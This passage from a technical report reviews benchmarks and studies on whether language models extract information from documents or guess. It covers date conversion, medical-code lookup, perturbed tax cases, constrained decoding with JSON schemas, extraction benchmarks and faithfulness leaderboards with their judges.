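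An instruction can also suit one text but not another. A prompt in *QueryGraph* (2026), which describes a system for planning searches, has the model interpret phrases such as "last month" relative to today's date. That works for a question typed today, but in a letter from 2019, "last month" means the month before the letter was written.

### Tests of date conversion

Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, had models convert jumbled dates and times to ISO form, such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" to 7111-02-26T01:45:00. GPT-5 got between 89% and 98% right, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 between 70% and 92%. The best of six conventional date-parsing programs got 36%. That string is unlikely to have appeared in the training data, and the year 7111 has almost no prior probability, so these scores are good evidence that the models worked the answers out from the input.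 However, the scores come from only 100 dates, and an answer counted as right if any ISO date in it was correct.

Gaere and von Wangenheim left out all-digit dates such as 03/04/2024 because they are ambiguous. The grading prompt in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts any valid reading of an ambiguous date. Neither test measures how often a model would choose the reading a supplier intended.

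*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) comes closer to what an invoice needs, because its answer format lets a model give two valid times or report that none exists. It tests calendar and clock problems, such as what time it is one minute after 1:59 on the night the clocks go forward (3:00). The models were small or cheap, and the best of them, GPT-5-nano, got 73% right on the 500 problems written in everyday language. On computer-generated problems, restating the required format raised the share of validly formatted answers from Phi-4, a small open model, from 75% to 98%, but the share of correct answers fell from 41% to 36%.

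Training helps, but perhaps less on text unlike the training data. Gaere and von Wangenheim trained small models on generated dates, and the models converted new dates from the same generator perfectly. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, small models trained on generated problems solved 75% to 87% of new generated problems, but only 37% to 45% of problems in everyday language.

### Medical codes from memory

A model can convert a date by following a rule, but no rule links "ataxia" to HP:0001251, the identifier assigned to it in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs and symptoms. The model must either have learned the pair in training or look it up.

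Early attempts relied on what models had learned in training. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of a billing code and asked for the code (*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*). GPT-4 returned the exact code for 34% of descriptions from ICD-10-CM, the system that US hospitals use for diagnoses, and for 50% of those from a system for procedures. Some of the wrong codes did not exist. Models generally did better on codes that the study's hospital used often.

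Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found the same dependence on familiarity across the whole Human Phenotype Ontology. GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 8.8% of the ontology's 18,988 terms. For the roughly 40% of terms that had never been used to describe a disease in the reference database, it was right 0.3% of the time. An identifier's frequency in databases and articles predicted success much better than the term's length or place in the hierarchy.

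GPT-4o did better with terms that doctors had used. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), it correctly mapped 62% of 1,820 terms from descriptions of neurological diseases. When it made a mistake, it had usually chosen the right term, or nearly the right one, but attached the wrong number. These errors fit the critics' view well, because the choice of term depended on the source while the number was only plausible.

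Newer models still do this. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary. When the models had no way to look codes up, 11% to 19% of the codes they returned did not exist in the current US release. The study's headline range of 20% to 55% counts each distinct code only once, even if a model repeated it.

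A program can catch most invented SNOMED codes with simple arithmetic, because the last digit of a real code is a check digit calculated from the others. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit. Real but wrong codes are harder to catch. When Born and colleagues told Opus exactly which phrases to label, it gave the right code for 45%, a non-existent code for 14% and, by subtraction, a real but wrong code for the other 41%. Catching every non-existent code would have caught only about a quarter of its errors.

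These accuracy figures need some caution because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to revise the answer key. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison in the system's favour. The bias does not affect whether a code exists.

They also found almost no link between how rare a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. This study measured something different from the one on the Human Phenotype Ontology, whose results it seems to contradict. A model that responds to a rare term with a real code for something else has failed to find the right code, but it hasn't invented one.

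### Looking codes up

Later systems let a model search the official list. In the study of neurological terms, a program found the 20 most similar entries for each term and put them in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 85%, and the older GPT-3.5 reached 88%. The models did not always choose the entry the program ranked highest. For "pale fundi" (the fundus is the back of the eye), the program ranked "Pale eyelashes" first, but GPT-3.5 chose "Depigmented fundus".

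Much of the benefit can come from the search. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on 437 expressions that people had typed into a search engine for primary-care codes. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 from memory. Taking the first search result, without any language model, scored 0.80, and the best models scored 0.87 when they chose from the results. Seeing the results raised GPT-4o's score by at most 0.31, which left it below the first-result baseline.

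The models in that study seldom declined to choose. Among the wrong codes that de Almeida and colleagues analysed, 35% were for expressions too vague to have a code, and another 16% were for expressions whose code the search had not found. In about half of these errors, the model should have returned nothing but instead returned a real code that was wrong for the expression.

Search can also make results worse. When Born and colleagues restricted models to five candidates for each phrase, invented codes almost disappeared, but Opus's F1 fell from 61% to 23%. A likely reason is that the right code was often missing from the five.

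Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave models more freedom to search. The models could browse the official index, read the coding guidelines and look up individual entries, and the software rejected any code that had not come up in a search. This setup raised Opus 4.6's F1 on rare ICD-10-CM codes from 0.18 to 0.35. On common codes, its F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.58, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly worse with the tools than from memory.

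In most of the remaining errors, the models either chose the wrong code from among real ones or never searched for a code they needed. For example, when a patient breaks a wrist in a fall, the guidelines may require codes for the cause and the place as well as the injury, but the doctor's description of the wrist doesn't prompt a search for the place. Between 66% and 86% of the missed codes for injuries and their causes had never appeared in any of the models' searches.

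*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses the text, locates candidate codes, assigns them and verifies them, in a fixed sequence. Yock and colleagues ran it with Opus 4.6, and its F1 on rare codes was 0.56, well above that of the free search. It did much worse than the free search on injuries and their causes, where its F1 was below 0.03.

Training on examples is an alternative to search. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), such training raised Llama 3-70B's F1 for exact ICD-10-CM codes from 0.18 to 0.70. But the training and test notes were both synthetic, and a model that stores codes in its weights will go out of date when the official list changes. In Born and colleagues' study, 3% to 5% of the codes that models produced from memory had already been withdrawn.

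### Familiar problems with changed details

A model can also give the right answer to a calculation because it has seen the problem before. Researchers test for this by changing a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, among other tasks. GPT-4 did much worse than in ordinary arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in school word problems. Scores fell, and they fell much further when an irrelevant remark was added.

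*Reasoners or Translators* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to tax law, which is closer to the work of an accounts department. The study used a published set of cases with questions such as how much tax Alice owes for 2015. In one condition, the model answered directly from the case and the statutes. In the other, it translated the case into facts in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a Prolog program calculated the tax. Experts had already written the statutes in Prolog, so the model had to translate only the case.

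The researchers then changed numbers in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the statutes, or did both. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct tax amounts.

| Model | Method | Original | Cases changed | Statutes changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Direct answer | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
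| Gemini 3 Pro | Prolog | 88 | 85 | 85 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct answer | 70 | 61 | 66 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prolog | 83 | 81 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Prolog | 82 | 77 | 80 | 80 |

GPT-5 got about three-quarters of the changed cases exactly right, though it could not have remembered their answers. It therefore probably worked out most of its correct answers to the original cases too. GPT-4o could hardly ever compute the tax itself, but it extracted the facts well enough for a program to do so in about 80% of cases.

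Scores fell further on yes-or-no questions that involved amounts. GPT-5's direct answers went from 98% correct on the original questions to 73% when both the cases and the statutes had changed, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95%. But this fall may be partly because the questions about changed cases used false amounts that differed from the true ones by only about 1% to 5%, so a rough estimate would not have been enough to reject them.

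Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested how well models recognised the original cases by asking them to pick each one out from among reworded versions. On a scale corrected for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4.1 between 31% and 37%. Models that recognised more of the cases tended to give better direct answers to the original questions. GPT-4.1's score on the yes-or-no questions about amounts did not fall when the details changed. This pattern suggests that memory inflated the original scores, but newer models are more capable and also more likely to have seen the cases, so the correlation alone can't separate the effect of memory from that of capability.

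Translation into Prolog was not always stable. o4-mini's score for tax amounts fell from 85% to 69% when only the statutes changed, which is odd because the text it had to translate stayed the same. On questions without calculations, answering directly generally worked better than translating into Prolog.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Adding up the line items on an invoice requires an exact running total, and one slip makes the result wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied how such errors build up. One task was to rearrange a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. Across 12 models, accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed between 19 and 31 swaps.

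If a model made an error in 2% of steps, it would complete 34 steps correctly about half the time. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. They fitted a formula in which each step is slightly riskier than the one before. For d steps, the chance of making no error is at most

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This gives a 78% chance of success for 10 steps, 50% for about 22 and 35% for 30. For a 95% chance, the limit is between two and three steps.

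On puzzles of more than 20 steps, models solved 17% to 42% on their own. With access to a program that solves such puzzles exactly, they solved 76% to 94%, and the remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the puzzle to the program or reporting its answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the design of these models limits how far they can track an exact state. Their evidence that this limit is fixed is thin, because they tried to overcome it through training in only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.5, and later ones may manage longer sequences. The puzzles also require a model to search for the right swaps, and adding up an invoice involves no such search.

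An accounts department can easily solve this problem by adding up the line items in a spreadsheet, which can handle any number of them. The model then only has to extract each amount correctly.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science, in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a certain kind of logical formula is true. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and under the hypothesis every method of solving the problem takes time that grows exponentially with n. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

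Until then, the hypothesis had been an open conjecture that many other results relied on, so the model had no known refutation to repeat. This rules out the claim that language models can only recombine known answers.

But it is weak evidence of how reliably a model handles routine records, because a model with a proof checker needs to succeed only occasionally. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the checker will reject all the failures. A model that read one invoice in 100 correctly would be useless, because no program can pick out the correct record without already having the invoice's correct contents to compare it with.

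Partial checks are possible, such as looking up a medical code in the official list or comparing a total with its line items. On the example invoice, however, the comparison would do harm if the software rejected every record that failed it and reran the model, because the faithful total of 1,010.00 would fail each time and 1,100.00 would pass.

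## Filling a large schema from a long document

The example invoice fits on one page and has only a few fields. An annual report can be a hundred pages long, and its schema may have hundreds of fields. The system has to return the values in a format that other software can read. On a task this large, a system can fail without misreading anything, so a low score is harder to interpret.

### What a schema enforces

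Most extraction systems return JSON, a text format that writes each field as a name followed by a value. A JSON Schema is a schema written in the same format. For three fields of the invoice, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
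  },
  "required": ["supplier", "date", "total"]
}
```

The pattern asks for four digits, two digits and two digits, with hyphens between them. The following output satisfies the schema:

```json
{"supplier": "Johnson Tools Ltd", "date": "2026-04-08", "total": 1100.00}
```

Every value in the output is wrong. The misspelling in the name was corrected, a 3 in the date was misread as an 8, and the total is the sum of the line items instead of the printed figure. The schema would even accept 2026-99-99 as a date, because the pattern only checks for digits.

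A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Software turns the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. At each step it sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

p_constrained(token) = p(token) ÷ Z, for each permitted token

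Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose the schema also requires a number for tax, and an invoice has a blank where the tax should be. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "null" (JSON's word for a blank), 0.06 to "0" and 0.04 to "2". The schema does not permit null, so Z is 0.10, and the program picks "0" 60% of the time and "2" 40% of the time. The model's most likely output was correct, but the constraint replaced it with a guess. If the schema had permitted a number or null, the program would have picked null 90% of the time.

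Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the right answer satisfies the constraint and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. At each step, the method divides the right token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1. The tax example doesn't meet the first condition, because the right answer there is null, which the constraint doesn't allow. The constraint also doesn't block wrong values in the right format. It allows both "Johnson" and "Jonhson", for example, because both are valid strings.

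### Whether format rules lower accuracy

Developers have long worried that a model reasons less well when it has to write JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on tasks such as school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several words. The models generally did worse when they had to answer in a set format, and stricter formats tended to lower their performance more.

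One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. A model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on the mathematics problems when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified a schema. Broken formatting may explain much of that difference, since the study reports a parsing error rate of 60% for Haiku's JSON on those problems.

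JSON mode helped with classification tasks, however. Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, and Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers leaves less room for error. Filling in a currency code is more like this task than like a mathematics problem.

dottxt, the company behind a constrained-decoding library called Outlines, objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. Two studies from 2026 have since separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. In six open models, asking for a format cost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, and blocking tokens cost another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered in ordinary prose first and converted the answer afterwards.

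Two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better on average with a format than without one, even when the software enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also handled enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points under enforced XML, another data format. Lee and colleagues treat this drop as a fault specific to that model.

In the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation in the open models tested when the prompt and expected format were the same. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, got 66.1% of last-letter problems right when the software blocked badly formed answers and 60.7% when it did not. The reasoning before the answer was identical in both cases. The two studies score answers differently, which may explain why Lee and colleagues found a 1.6-point loss. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in an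 unreadable format as wrong, so the constraint raises the score by preventing format errors. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even when the format was broken, which removes most of that benefit. Both groups attribute most of the original loss to the prompt.

These tests measure reasoning, and much of extraction needs little reasoning. Some fields do need it, such as a date written as 03/04/2026, where the model has to work out which number is the month. In such cases, the results suggest putting a field for the evidence before the field for the date.

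### Fewer gaps, more wrong values

LLMStructBench tests how a schema affects extraction itself. Tenckhoff and colleagues used 995 synthetic office e-mails, such as sick-leave requests and computer fault reports, with schemas of about five to ten fields. They ran 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, under five prompting strategies that differed in whether the prompt contained the schema and an example, and in what the software enforced.

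| In the prompt | Enforced by software | Records fully correct | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | Records with no usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | Any valid JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example | Any valid JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| No schema | The schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
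| Schema and example | The schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

The second and last rows differ only in enforcement. Enforcing the schema nearly eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved the gaps, but wrong or extra values rose by almost half, and the number of fully correct records hardly changed. Part of the rise occurred because a reply that can't be parsed adds no wrong values to the count. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 almost always produced usable output under both strategies, so this does not explain why it got 433 records fully right without enforcement and 364 with it.

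An accounts department might prefer missing values to wrong ones, because a program can easily detect a missing value but can't easily tell a wrong value in the right format from a correct one.

Some of the "wrong" values may be harmless, though. The schema for computer faults includes a detailed description of the issue, which two careful people would word differently, but a record counts as fully correct only if it matches the answer key exactly. Only about half of GPT-4o's records did, yet it scored 0.96 on the study's version of F1, which gives partial credit for similar wording.

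### Contextual AI's benchmark

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are called ExtractBench, and both come from companies that sell extraction products. Contextual AI released the first in February. It is the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues that separates omissions from hallucinations. It has only 35 documents, but their answer keys contain 12,867 values, which people spent about 68 hours preparing. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, received each PDF and its schema.

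| Documents | Average pages | Fields in schema | Average tokens in answer key | Valid output | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 3,416 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 883 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,366 | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 3 | 31 | 3,222 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial filings | 60 | 369 | 24,418 | 0% | 0% |

The credit agreements were the longest documents and produced the best results. Those results would have been better still without the Claude models' 100-page limit on PDFs, which excluded all ten agreements. The other four models returned valid output for every agreement and passed 81% to 87% of the fields. Finding 13 facts in 137 pages was apparently much easier than writing out a research paper's hundred or more references.

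No model returned valid output for any of the financial filings. Contextual AI found that 19 of the 42 replies were empty. Another 20 had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids. A short program can remove such commas, but on the benchmark these replies scored zero, whatever values they contained. The scores therefore tell us almost nothing about whether the models read the filings correctly.

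The volume of output does not fully explain the zero either. The research papers needed slightly more output than the filings, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each returned valid JSON for five of the six papers. The 369-field schema seems to have added its own difficulty. But the benchmark has only five types of document, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of fields from everything else that makes a financial filing hard.

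The 12.5% for sports results needs similar care, because a list of athletes can fail as a whole if its structure differs from the key, even when most of its names and times are right. The figure doesn't mean that the models misread seven values out of eight.

Constrained decoding should have prevented the stray commas. But when Contextual AI repeated the experiment with each provider's version of constrained decoding, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because the services refused some schemas before generating anything. All of them rejected the CV schema, which accounts for 26 of the net loss of 30 valid outputs. Where a service accepted the schema, results varied. The share of fields that GPT-5.2 passed on research papers rose from 6% to 51%, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%.

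### LlamaIndex's benchmark

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex published the second ExtractBench in July. It has 370 documents with 4,869 pages, including scans and handwritten forms, and it compares 14 systems. These include single calls to a model, commercial extraction services, and coding agents, in which a model can open files, write programs and revise its answer. Each system's score is its F1 averaged over documents, with a zero for any document where it returns nothing.

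| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Overall | Documents completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (LlamaIndex's product) | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 370 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (coding agent) | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 370 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (coding agent) | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 336 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (single call) | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% | 79.8% | 327 |
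| GPT-5.4 Nano (single call) | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 74.9% | 366 |

LlamaIndex's own product ranked first, but the company also wrote the schemas and chose its rivals' settings, including low reasoning effort for Codex and Gemini, so the ranking is somewhat suspect. The pattern within each system is more informative, although only 20 of the documents have more than 50 pages.

On those documents, Gemini's average precision was 83.7% and its average recall 26.5%. Most of the values it returned were right, but it left out most of what the schema asked for. In LlamaIndex's scoring, precision and recall can differ only when a list has missing or surplus records, so Gemini must have dropped whole rows. It scored 87.9% when it had to find a few facts in a long text, and 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows.

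No model could write out the largest tables in a single reply. One 114-page list of a bankrupt company's creditors contains 86,242 values, which would need over 430,000 tokens at five tokens per value. A coding agent can avoid this problem by writing a program to read the rows, and the agents were prompted to do this for large, regular tables. Claude Code scored 87.8% on the largest tables and Codex 78.9%. Where the agents wrote a program, it did the copying, so the score mostly reflects whether the model understood the table's layout. This approach is more expensive, with Codex costing an average of 27.8 cents per page, compared with 1 cent for Gemini.

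The July results also show that some current systems can fill a schema with hundreds of fields. The schemas for bundles of American tax returns have more than 1,300. Codex and Qwen3.6 35B, an open model called once per document, both completed every document with a schema of over 150 fields, scoring 90.3% and 87.8% respectively on those documents. Gemini returned nothing even for a 152-field wage statement. These scores are not comparable with Contextual AI's, partly because LlamaIndex counts a correctly blank field as a right value and much of a tax return can be blank. But the differences between systems suggest that the failures depend heavily on the software around the model.

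### The right figure from the wrong year

A long document, or a collection of similar ones, can contain several values that fit the same field. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Brief, describes a test of this problem that the AI vendor Seekr published in November 2026. Seekr put 80 questions about the US Treasury's annual financial statements to two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

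| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct year's statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| That statement with similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The search caused most of the drop in the last row by selecting the wrong statements. The middle row is more relevant to how models read, because the right statement was always in the prompt. With the other years added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. Seekr traced which document had influenced each answer and attributes the errors to models drawing on the wrong year. The numbers are small, Seekr has an interest in the problem, and newer models may do better.

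If that is right, the models were extracting information. A figure from the 2022 statement is wrong for 2023, but the model took it from a document it was given.

### Sorting the failures by cause

All these failures lower a benchmark score, but they have different causes, and only some of them help show whether a model extracts information or produces plausible text.

| Failure | Example | Bearing on reading versus guessing |
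|---|---|---|
| Output limit or refused schema | The 0% on financial filings in Contextual AI's test | None. It is an engineering limit. |
| Truncated list | Gemini's 26.5% recall on long documents in LlamaIndex's test | Mostly an engineering limit. The values it did return are evidence of reading. |
| Wrong occurrence | A Treasury figure from another year | The model read a value but selected the wrong one. |
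| Value in the wrong field | A column heading returned as a patient's name | The model read a value but linked it to the wrong field. |
| Invented value for a blank | A purchase-order number for an empty box | The model guessed, unless the schema forbade a blank. |

Truncated lists are hard to explain if models only produce plausible text, because such a model could keep adding believable names and addresses to a creditor list until it ran out of room. Gemini instead returned mostly correct values and then omitted the rest of the list. LlamaIndex attributes this to limits on how much a system can process in one pass. Models might also lose their place, as they do when copying repetitive strings, or stop before they have to. The scores do not distinguish between these causes.

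When a model takes a value from the wrong place in a document or puts it in the wrong field, it has failed at selection or binding. The experiments on models' internals suggest that such failures are likely in the middle of long lists. A prior can still contribute, for instance if a model tends to treat the largest amount on a page as the total. The substitution test can help identify where a wrong answer came from. If a tester changes the 2022 figure and the wrong answer for 2023 changes with it, the answer came from the 2022 statement.

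Some errors can be hard to assign to a row of the table. One of LlamaIndex's documents is a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. GPT-5.4 Nano gave a patient's name as "RECIPIENT NAME", the column heading, and the patient's ID as 012345678901, which looks made up. But LlamaIndex says the model's errors on this page came from treating headings and header fields as data, so the number may well have been printed there.

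On the same notice, the extraction service Datalab filled a blank status field with "APPROVES", the status of the claim that the field belonged to. Contextual AI's rule would count this as a hallucination, but the value was on the page, so the error looks more like a misplaced value. A count of hallucinations can therefore include values that a system read from the document.

A misread value can also be partly a guess. On a degraded scan of a list of lawyers, the small open model Lift 9B changed the surname "GRUNEIR" to "GRUNER", much as a model might change "Jonhson" to "Johnson". But it also changed "GOOD" to "GODIC", which a preference for likely words would not produce.

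Inventing values for fields that the document leaves blank is the clearest sign that a model is guessing. LlamaIndex calls this the characteristic failure on dense forms, but its published precision and recall do not show how often it happens. To measure that, a tester would have to score the blank fields separately, using a schema that allows null in each one.

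## Measuring faithfulness to a source, and what a citation proves

An extraction benchmark can compare each value with an answer key. But no key can list every acceptable wording of a document summary or a long answer about a document, so researchers check these outputs against the source.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The basic method is to split the output into separate claims, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports:

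faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a model summarises the example invoice in four claims. The customer's files show that the order number was 4471, and the supplier later confirms that it meant to charge 1,100.00.

| Claim | Does the invoice support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is a limited company | Yes | Yes |
| The customer owes 1,010.00 | Yes | No |
| The purchase-order number is 4471 | No | Yes |
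| The line items add up to 1,010.00 | No | No |

The faithfulness score is 2/4, or 50%. The third claim is true, but the purchase-order box is empty, so the claim lowers the score as much as the false one below it.

Splitting an answer into claims can be hard. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins in which the word "tallest" has its own citation. The checker has to use the rest of the sentence to reconstruct the full claim, which is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

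The checker can be an entailment model (a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another), a large language model acting as a judge, or a person. Entailment models need little enough compute to run on thousands of documents. Language-model judges can follow more detailed instructions. People are slow and expensive, but researchers use their verdicts to evaluate the other two.

A faithfulness score doesn't measure omissions. A summary with only one claim gets 100% if the source supports that claim, so a second measure is needed for usefulness.

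### Two leaderboards

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark measures faithfulness, which it calls "grounding". Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model has to write a long answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) explains that judge models first disqualify answers that don't do what the user asked. They then count an answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it. The final score combines the judgments of several models to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

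When the benchmark launched in December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second version of the benchmark, with improved judges, followed in December 2025 as one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Another of those tests consists of factual questions that the model must answer from memory.

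| Model | Grounding in a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The scores in the two columns aren't closely related. o3 answered almost twice as many questions correctly from memory as Gemini 2.5 Flash but did about half as well with a document, though some of its answers may have failed because they didn't meet the request. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was somewhat less faithful to the document. If models answered document questions mainly from parametric knowledge, we would expect those with the most knowledge to score highest in both columns.

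By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Leading models can get such scores even if far less than a quarter of what they write about a document is unsupported. If an answer contains 15 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported by the document, the chance that all of them are supported is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%.

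The other well-known leaderboard comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara asks models to summarise articles using only the information in them. In late 2025 it replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Its own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara also reports how often each model agrees to write a summary, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles.

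At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for technical articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. Vectara notes that several of the models above 10% are reasoning models but doesn't test why. Reasoning models may add inferences, which the prompt doesn't allow, where a smaller model would leave them out.

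### Errors of automatic judges

A leaderboard score also depends on the judge. Cheng and colleagues published a detailed comparison of their judge with human annotators for the image part of their suite. There, the judge checks for claims that contradict the picture, common knowledge or a list of facts written by people. It caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked, but people agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions it reported.

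Errors of this size matter most when hallucinations are rare. The judge passed 82.3% of the cases in which people found no contradiction, so it wrongly flagged 17.7%. If h is the true rate of contradictions, a judge like this one would report

0.783 × h + 0.177 × (1 − h)

For a model with a true rate of 5%, that gives a measured rate of 20.7%. For a model with a true rate of 10%, it gives 23.8%. Given enough examples, the judge would still rank the two models correctly, but it would overstate both rates and make the second model look only slightly worse. The judges for the document test may be more or less accurate than this.

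Judges can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to pick out the passages in Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a query, and compared their choices with those of people who had highlighted every relevant passage. The two often differed considerably. The models had particular trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant, as is usually the case when someone checks one value against a contract. Leaderboards are mostly used to choose among the best systems, but Saha and colleagues cite a study of search systems in which automatic and human rankings agreed much less when only the 20 best were compared.

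A different judge can give a very different figure. FaithJudge is a language model that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people before it scores an output. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 11.9% for GPT-4.1. On the second version of FACTS Grounding, 54.4% of GPT-4.1's answers failed. The tasks and scoring rules differ as well as the judges, so the gap doesn't mean either figure is wrong. An accounts department couldn't use either figure to estimate how often GPT-4.1 invents a purchase-order number.

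### Support and origin

Many systems cite a passage or page for each statement so that people can check it. A citation could mean that the passage supports the statement, or that the model got the statement from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. They define a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

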